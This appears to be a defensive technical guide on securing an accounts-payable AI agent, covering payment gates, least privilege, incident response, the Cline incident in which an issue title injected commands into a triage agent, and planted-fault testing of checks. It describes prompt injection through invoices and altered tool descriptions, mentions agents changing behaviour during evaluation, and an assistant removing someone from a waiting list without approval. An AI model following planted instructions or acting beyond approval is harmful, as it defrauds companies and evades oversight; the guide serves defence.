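Reddy and colleagues' removal test only weakly supports their claim that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain. Success fell by 2 points when they removed that gate from a set of five, and rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any one of the others. The passenger gate, one of those four, had never blocked a legitimate call. A company might reasonably keep such a gate even if the agent finishes fewer tasks, since it presumably has a reason for the rule the gate enforces.

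The researchers wrote their gates from the policy, tested them on one set of airline tasks, and didn't test whether a firmer prompt would have worked as well. The manufacturer therefore shouldn't expect a 12-point gain on invoices. But its payment tool has the same weakness as the airline's cancellation tool, because it drafts a payment to any account number of the right length.

### A payment gate for the accounts-payable agent

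The manufacturer's gate makes four comparisons before the host creates a draft.

```
check_payment(payment):
    if any lookup below fails:
        ESCALATE "could not check"

    supplier = supplier_register.find(payment.supplier)
    if there is no such supplier:
        REFUSE "unknown supplier"

    if payment.account differs from supplier.account
       or supplier.account has changed since the last phone check:
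        ESCALATE "bank details not confirmed"

    order = purchase_orders.find(payment.order)
    if there is no such order
       or order.supplier differs from payment.supplier
       or payment.amount is more than order.amount_still_owed:
        ESCALATE "no matching order"

    if payment.amount is more than £5,000:
        ESCALATE "above the limit"

    PERMIT
```

The bank-details test has two parts because an attack like the grey sentence on the invoice could already have made the agent change the supplier register. The new account number would then match the register. The date of the last phone check would still expose the change, provided the agent can't edit that date. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the register or the purchase orders either, because the gate relies on those records.

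Each draft reduces the amount still owed on an order, so the gate also catches many duplicate payments. It would miss a second payment of £1,250 against an order with £3,000 outstanding, so the manufacturer should also refuse any invoice number it has already paid.

The gate escalates when a lookup fails. Reddy and colleagues instead let a call through if their gate crashed, so that bugs in the gate wouldn't block legitimate calls. For payments, that would let an attacker get past the gate by submitting a malformed value that crashed it.

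The host must also execute exactly the call that the gate checked. If the clerk releases the day's drafts at five o'clock, the gate should run again then, because somebody may have changed the register since the morning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, similarly warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid.

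The gate will still let some bad payments through. For example, an invoice can match a genuine order even though the goods never arrived.

### Limiting what a missed fault can reach

A gate checks only the calls that pass through it. Malicious code inside a skill or package can open files and connect to the internet without going through the host, so the company also has to restrict what that code can reach.

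The joint guidance describes a hypothetical company much like the manufacturer. The company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, the attacker's actions look like the trusted agent's usual work, which delays detection.

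The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Accounts payable doesn't obviously qualify, but it comes closer if the agent can only draft payments, because drafting a payment doesn't move money.

Under least privilege, the mailbox tool could read one folder but not send mail, the register would be read-only, and the payment tool could create drafts but not release them. Each tool would have its own credential, so a stolen one wouldn't work on the others. Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant, which constantly needs new access, and staff will be tempted to grant it permanent access to everything.

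Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. Thoughtworks recommends replacing long-lived keys with short-lived ones that allow only a narrow set of actions. Attackers have used stolen developer credentials within hours, so a key that lasts a day offers much less protection than one that lasts ten minutes. Even a ten-minute key doesn't help while malicious code is still running in the agent's environment, because the code can steal the next key too.

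A sandbox that restricts outbound traffic can limit the damage from code that has passed every earlier check. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace that opened a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server, which the attacker could use to connect back. The extension also sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. Restricting those machines to approved addresses would have blocked both the connection and the transfer of the names.

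Limited privileges reduced the damage. Cursor said that the remote login needed a service that only an administrator could switch on, and the extension lacked administrator rights on most Mac and Windows machines. It could still install its start-up files and send its report.

Outbound limits don't stop data from leaving through an approved service. If the agent may send free text to the supplier database, an attacker can put invoices in that text. The manufacturer's own small server prevents this by passing on only a supplier number.

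### When a person should approve an action

Human review is most useful when an action is hard to undo and the decision depends on something code can't look up. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) calls an action reversible if the host can restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation. By this definition, a draft payment is reversible, but a released payment or a sent email isn't.

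Small actions can be irreversible too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an August news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it couldn't reverse the removal.

According to TechInformed, the joint guidance recommends human approval for actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Taken literally, the recommendation on network egress would require approval for every supplier lookup. It seems more workable to read it as requiring approval only when the agent tries to contact a new address.

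The number of prompts matters because people stop reading them. Metere argues that operators under load approve everything, so a gate that fires on every irreversible call no longer works as a check. He gives no measurements, and how quickly attention fades will vary with the person and the task. In the airline study, the four gates blocked at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with GPT-4o mini, so escalating those calls would have required a person to step into a third of all runs. The researchers' audit found that about one in five of those gates' blocks was mistaken, or about one in 13 without the baggage gate. A company should therefore find and fix its inaccurate gates before they start sending approval requests to people.

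Metere proposes asking only about irreversible calls, and no longer asking once a skill is verified and the call is within its declared access. However, his lowest level of verification requires only that a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches for it, with no test. This is surprisingly weak, given that he warns against trusting signatures. His basic list of capabilities also specifies a payment's currency and amount but not its recipient.

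The proposal would be useful for low-value actions such as sending a standard acknowledgement. For payments, it makes more sense to choose what the clerk sees based on the payment itself. Suppose the agent processes 200 invoices a day and the gate escalates 10. At five minutes each, the clerk needs 50 minutes to examine those 10 properly and can release the rest as a batch. Examining all 200 this carefully would take nearly 17 hours.

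The approval screen should show the exact call, not the agent's summary of it, next to the values from the company's own records. If nobody answers in time, the host should refuse the call.

### Responding to a bad dependency

Suppose the manufacturer learns that the number-format package, which the currency skill installs, has contained malware for three weeks. The response has six steps.

1. Stop the agent with a control outside it, and disconnect its machine from the network. Advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) in July includes a way to halt an agent among the controls a company may need. Closing the program isn't enough. In the Cursor attack, the tunnel kept running after the user closed the editor, and start-up files were there to restore it after a reboot. The company should copy the disk and logs before it wipes anything.
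2. Find the affected runs. The company searches its logs for every run that loaded the bad version, starting from the day it was installed rather than the day somebody noticed. The logs therefore need to include the hash of each component. *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own* reports that the joint guidance also wants them to cover tool calls, memory, decisions and actions, and that agents should have no write access to them.
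3. Revoke and replace credentials, without waiting for the log search to finish. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Cursor told affected developers to replace every credential that had been on the machine, and to do so from a trusted device. The company then tries each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.
4. Undo the agent's actions. It is better to correct individual records than to restore a whole backup, because a three-week-old copy of the supplier register would also lose the clerks' legitimate changes. For payments that have already left, the company has to ask the bank to recall them, and should do so at once.
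5. Clear stored memory. Some agents keep notes between tasks, and an instruction planted in a note can survive the clean-up and steer the agent again. The company deletes everything the agent has stored since the first affected run, including summaries and cached files.
6. Re-admit the component as if it were new, with full vetting and a new approved hash. The agent can restart on a small batch of invoices that the clerk checks by hand. Cursor went further and shut down its whole marketplace, then rebuilt it before bringing it back online, as CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports.

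Thoughtworks advises companies to rehearse such a response with their engineering and security teams. A rehearsal would show whether anyone can identify which runs used a particular package.

The second step is difficult if malicious code acted without going through the host, because the host then has no record of what it did. Metere proposes comparing the changes that actually happened to a set of records with the changes that the log lists as approved and carried out. If a change happened but isn't listed, something bypassed the gate or hit the wrong target. If a change is listed but didn't happen, the log is false or an action failed without anyone noticing.

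In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that Metere planted and raised no false alarms. But he planted only the four kinds of fault that the comparison catches by definition, so the result mainly confirms that his program works as intended. The comparison checks which record changed but not what the agent wrote there, so it would miss a wrong amount in the right field. It would also miss an attacker who read data without changing it. After three weeks of malware, the manufacturer should assume that the attacker has read everything the agent could.

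### The Cline incident

In February 2026, an attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. The two first-hand accounts are *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (who blogs as adnanthekhan), and the company's *Post-mortem*, by Rizwan (2026).

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent to its GitHub repository to sort bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, could run shell commands. Khan tested a planted instruction in a copy of the repository, and the agent followed it every time.

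The sorting job had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's source code, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published nightly test versions. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could plant files there, wait for the nightly job to load them, and steal the nightly job's publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and sent several reminders, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page that staff used to confirm the change showed no active tokens, because it didn't list the exposed one.

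The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and he passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit may well have been correct, but it couldn't show that the credentials were safe, because a stolen token doesn't show up in the releases until someone uses it. Rizwan's account omits Khan's warning. According to Khan, Cline later acknowledged that he had been right.

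On 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added install script that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

The table is based on the assumption that the attacker took the route Khan described. Rizwan presents that route as the cause, but Khan, writing before the rogue release, called it only the most obvious explanation for the tampering he had seen in the nightly job.

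| What went wrong | Check that would have stopped the attack at this point |
|---|---|
| An agent open to any GitHub user could run shell commands | Least privilege: read-only tools |
| Text in an issue could make the agent install a package | A gate that refuses commands outside a short list |
| The sorting job could plant files that the release job loaded | Separate sandboxes, with no shared files in release jobs |
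| The nightly job's credentials also worked for ordinary releases | Separate credentials for test versions |
| Nobody acted on Khan's report for over five weeks | A monitored address for security reports |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | Trying the exposed token after revoking it |
| Users installed version 2.3.0 | A hold of several days on new releases |

A human approval step can only stop actions that go through it. Cline told Khan that maintainers had to approve production releases, but the stolen token let its holder publish to npm directly, without that approval.

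Short-lived credentials would have made the token useless by 17 February, but they wouldn't have stopped an attacker who published while still in control of the nightly job. Cline now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens. It has also stopped using shared temporary files in any job that handles publishing credentials, which closes the route to the nightly job. It removed the issue-sorting agent and says any replacement will be read-only.

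A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test code before Khan published his findings. If so, keeping the flaw secret for longer would not have protected Cline.

Endor Labs, a software security company, rated the impact as low because the script installed OpenClaw without starting it, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole credentials from every machine that updated in those eight hours. Endor Labs advises users to watch for packages that suddenly lack their usual provenance record. That may not have helped here, because Rizwan mentions such records only for version 2.4.0 and later. If earlier versions had none, users would not have seen a change. The hold on new releases would have worked whether or not earlier versions had these records.

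## Testing whether the checks work

If Cline's staff had tried the exposed token instead of relying on a management page, they would have seen that it still worked. The manufacturer could be just as wrong about its own checks. If its filter hasn't raised an alarm for a month, there may have been no attacks, or the filter may have stopped working when somebody updated the mailbox tool. To find out, the manufacturer has to plant faults and see whether its checks catch them.

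Buyers and auditors can conclude little from a vendor's claim to block 99% of attacks unless they know how many attacks were tested and of what kind, which version of the agent was used, and how many harmless tasks the product also blocked.

### Setting up the test

The manufacturer tests a copy of the accounts-payable agent that has the same model version, prompts, tools and gates, but uses invented suppliers and a payment tool with no connection to a bank. Each trial starts from a fresh copy, so a note or file left by one trial can't affect the next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so the tasks should look like a normal day's work, and the suppliers' names shouldn't reveal that it's a test.

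Every planted fault needs a harmless twin, which is the same task without the fault. Otherwise a host that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results then include two rates:

- The miss rate is the number of planted faults that took effect, divided by the number that reached the agent.
- The false-block rate is the number of harmless tasks that the checks wrongly stopped, divided by the number of harmless tasks in the test.

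Suppose the checks stop 6 of 300 harmless invoices, or 2%. If the manufacturer receives 200 invoices a day and the clerk spends five minutes on each false alarm, false alarms would take about 20 minutes a day. The manufacturer can probably accept that, but it should know this before it buys the product.

| Planted fault | What counts as a miss | Evidence to record | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless counterfeit converter | It runs outside the vetting sandbox, or a reviewer approves it | Hash of each program that ran; processes, files and connections; output | No misses in 60 trials |
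| Altered tool description | New text reaches the model, or the host calls the altered tool | Tool list as received; hashes; the model's full context; calls | No misses in 60 different alterations |
| Truncated or false return | The agent drafts a payment with a wrong value | Return before and after the change; which checks fired; draft; true values | No misses in 300 trials |
| Instruction in an invoice | It changes a record, payment or outgoing message | Register and outbox before and after; every call the agent proposed | No misses in 300 trials |

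The manufacturer should also set a limit on wrongly blocked tasks for each row before testing starts. The evidence has to come from logs that the agent can't edit, because the agent's own account of a run may be wrong.

### Planting each fault

The manufacturer can make the counterfeit with the method Xu and colleagues used in SINGED, taking a working invoice converter and adding one line that sends a message to a listener on the same machine. Nothing leaves the machine, but the log shows the message as clearly as it would show a real leak. Before any agent sees the candidates, the tester runs them all on sample invoices and discards the set unless all the outputs match, the genuine converters do nothing forbidden, and the counterfeit does exactly one forbidden thing. No name or file may reveal which converter is the counterfeit.

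The tester then varies the counterfeit's position in the list and how deep in the code the added line is. Some trials should offer only the counterfeit, because models with perfect scores in SINGED often ran a counterfeit when they had no alternative. The tester should also submit the counterfeit for ordinary vetting without warning the reviewer, to test both the sandbox and the person reading its log.

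To test the description check, the manufacturer runs its own imitation of the supplier lookup and changes the tool list after approval. Some changes should come mid-session. The NSA notes that the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use. Other alterations could add a parameter, a new tool or invisible characters. The harmless test case is the approved list with its fields in a different order. Ordinary code compares the hashes, so repeating one alteration 60 times would add almost nothing. It's better to try 60 different alterations once each and treat any miss as a bug.

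A small program between the tool and the host can test the checks for false returns by dropping the last page of an invoice, cutting a list in half or swapping one account number for another of the right length. The program must record whether it changed anything. In the fault-injection study by Kaynar and colleagues, 118 of 2,100 planted faults never fired because the agent never made the call that would have triggered them. Suppose the manufacturer runs 100 trials, the program changes nothing in 30 of them, and the checks miss the fault in 7 of the other 70. The miss rate is then 10% (7 of 70), but dividing by all 100 trials would give 7%.

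The planted invoice contains an instruction to replace a supplier's account number with one that the tester chose. The tester then checks the supplier register to see whether the account number has changed. The instruction should appear in different places, such as the PDF, the covering email and the notes field. The harmless versions of the invoice should contain ordinary requests, such as "please quote the invoice number with your payment", because a filter is most likely to misclassify sentences like these as attacks.

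A test of the whole agent can hide a broken check. If the model ignores 59 of 60 planted instructions, only one bad call reaches the payment gate, so the gate is tested only once. The tester should also send bad payments directly to the gate and planted text directly to the filter. The test of the whole agent estimates the manufacturer's overall risk, while the separate tests show how well each check would work if the others failed.

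### How much a clean result proves

Even if the checks miss none of the planted instructions in 60 trials, the true miss rate may be above zero. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)^n. At a miss rate of 5%, the chance of 60 clean trials is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials closely approximates this limit, so a claim of less than 1% needs about 300 clean trials.

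Agents in SINGED never ran a counterfeit listed second in the first study but did so once in the replication. The two results are compatible, because seeing no cases in 60 trials does not rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

If the plan allows for a few misses, it needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Misses allowed | Trials to claim a rate below 5% | Trials to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
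| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The manufacturer has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans 60 trials without a miss but extends the test to 93 after seeing one, a check with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about 7% of the time, instead of just under 5%. If the manufacturer fixes the cause of the miss, it has to restart the count.

The trials must also be independent. Running each of 12 invoices five times gives 60 trials, but if the agent treats an invoice the same way every time, the tester has only 12 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 22%.

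A summary of the results might look like this, with invented figures.

| Test | Faults that reached the agent | Misses | Upper limit on miss rate | Harmless tasks | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit converter | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 60 | 9 |
| Altered description | 60 | 0 | None calculated | 60 | 0 |
| Truncated or false return | 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 300 | 12 |
| Instruction in an invoice | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 6 |

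The third test fails because the plan allowed no misses in 300 trials. The first passes on misses but blocks 15% of legitimate converters. That may be acceptable for a company that needs a new converter twice a year, but not for a software team that installs packages every hour. The second has no upper limit because the tester chose the alterations instead of drawing them at random.

### Attackers who adapt

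These limits apply only to faults like the ones in the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a planted instruction and the agent obeys three of them. A tester who tries 60 at random has about an 83% chance of finding none of the three. An attacker can keep trying until one works and then put that wording on every invoice, so the miss rate for those invoices could be close to 100%, even though it is 0.3% for random wordings.

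The manufacturer also needs a red team, because more random trials won't solve this problem. A red team knows how the checks work and tries to defeat them, changing its approach after each failure. The results should include what the team knew, how many attempts it made, and in how many scenarios it defeated the checks at least once. If it never succeeded, the manufacturer has learned that this team failed with this much effort, but can't use that to calculate a limit on the failure rate against a different attacker.

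Random trials are still useful for ordinary faults. Truncated invoices arrive even when no one is attacking, so a random sample from the company's real suppliers and file types can give a good estimate of how often the checks miss one.

### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tools, prompts and checks that was tested. Xu and colleagues found large differences even between versions of the same model. Kimi K2.5 ran the counterfeit in 22 of 75 trials, all of them among the 25 where the counterfeit came first in the list. Kimi K3 never ran it on the main tasks when given a choice.

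The Australian Signals Directorate recommends evaluating agents continuously during development, and with different models, tools and levels of access. Running all 720 planted faults after every small change would be slow, so the manufacturer could run a few dozen each time and the full set when it changes the model. A new model shouldn't affect the hash comparison, but new host software might. A monthly run would also catch changes that nobody told the manufacturer about, such as changes to a model hosted by its provider.

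The manufacturer should keep some test cases secret from the people who tune the agent, much as Gray Swan does with its benchmark, and replace them from time to time. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also evaluates models on data it withholds, through a testbed programme it launched in July.

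### Model judges and ground truth

Another model can help decide which of hundreds of trials failed, but how consistently models judge them depends heavily on the question. Kaynar and colleagues asked two Claude models to sort 216 runs into types of behaviour, such as retrying too often or drifting from the goal. The models chose the same category for 67% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers gave them the true answers and asked only whether each run was correct, fabricated or an honest failure, agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.91.

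Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so even the second result doesn't measure accuracy directly. It also isn't good enough to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. If the judges disagree on 6% of 300 trials, 18 results are in doubt, but a true miss rate of 1% would produce only about three misses.

The test plan avoids most of this problem because the tester planted the faults and knows the right answers. Code can check whether the register changed, which program ran, and whether the draft has the correct account number. A model judge is useful for questions about free text, such as whether the agent's message warned the clerk about a missing page. But a person should first label a sample of messages, so that the manufacturer knows how often the judge reports a warning that isn't there and how often it misses one.

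### What the agencies recommend

The broadest official advice is the joint guidance, whose six agencies come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate text has a part on third-party components, which recommends that organisations:

- confirm that components come from trusted sources and are up to date;
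- keep a registry of trusted components, and consult CISA's guidance on software bills of materials when buying agents;
- allow only approved tools and versions, and regularly verify that these are still secure;
- log tool use and results in a form people can read;
- restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly;
- forbid agents to change their own privileges;
- write tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

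Most of this matches the checks described earlier, but two points need care. Taken literally, "up to date" would mean installing an hour-old release, so it needs to be combined with a waiting period. The same part also suggests having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but they may all make the same mistake if they run on the same model and read the same false record.

The NSA guidance on MCP, also from May 2026, is more technical. It advises companies to treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, even when the tool has been vetted, and to run servers locally when they process private data. It also recommends logging the exact parameters of each call, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Companies are advised to scan their networks regularly for unapproved MCP servers. The guidance warns that security proxies designed for MCP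 are still immature.

NIST's work on agents is less complete. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its main catalogue of security controls. NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents, but as of 20 October the only draft text it had listed was an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce their effects, with comments due by 18 December.

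NIST staff and a co-author also published ten principles for agent identity in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles would separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, which is also the purpose of a gate. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and a detailed practice guide is still to come.

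NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (16 October 2026) covers incidents in which agents don't act as intended or authorised. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says the practices may also apply to those who deploy them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance recommends testing controls with a red team before deployment and bringing in independent auditors. It also suggests planting canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. The manufacturer could put a fake password file where no invoice task would need it.

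The document's definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If the agent changed a bank account because it followed an instruction in an invoice, the manufacturer would have a security incident but not a control incident. A company that counted only control incidents would miss the fourth kind of planted fault.

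### Advice, duties and what a company can test

None of these documents creates a legal duty for the manufacturer. The joint guidance states that it is general material, not legal advice, the NSA offers its document "as is", and the October practices are voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) also promises "voluntary guidelines". Legal duties come from sources such as laws, regulators and contracts. Under the October practices, according to The Vanguard USA, organisations should meet any legal requirement to report cyber incidents to CISA, and are separately asked to share further details voluntarily.

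Some of the recommendations are specific enough to test.

| Recommendation | Source | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only approved tools and versions | Australian Signals Directorate | Request an unlisted version and confirm that the host refuses it |
| Forbid agents to change their own privileges | Australian Signals Directorate | Send such a request with the agent's credentials |
| Log parameters and result hashes | NSA | Reconstruct a randomly chosen run from the logs alone |
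| Scan for unapproved MCP servers | NSA | Start one on the network and time how long the scan takes to find it |
| Verify containment before restarting agents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Try a blocked address and the shutdown control before the restart |

Some requirements are too vague to test. No test can show that a source is "trusted" until the company says which publishers it trusts and why. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using only components that their owner fully understands. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a strict reading of this advice would rule out agents.

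The same guidance says that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is fair for an entire agent facing an unknown attacker, but too pessimistic for individual checks. For example, a company can test whether its host refuses an unlisted version, and an auditor can repeat the test.

A buyer can make a testable recommendation binding by writing it into a contract. The contract could require the vendor to run the four planted-fault tests on every new model version, report all misses and wrongly blocked tasks, and let the buyer rerun a random sample. This would be better than a clause requiring the vendor to "follow the joint guidance", which would be hard to enforce.
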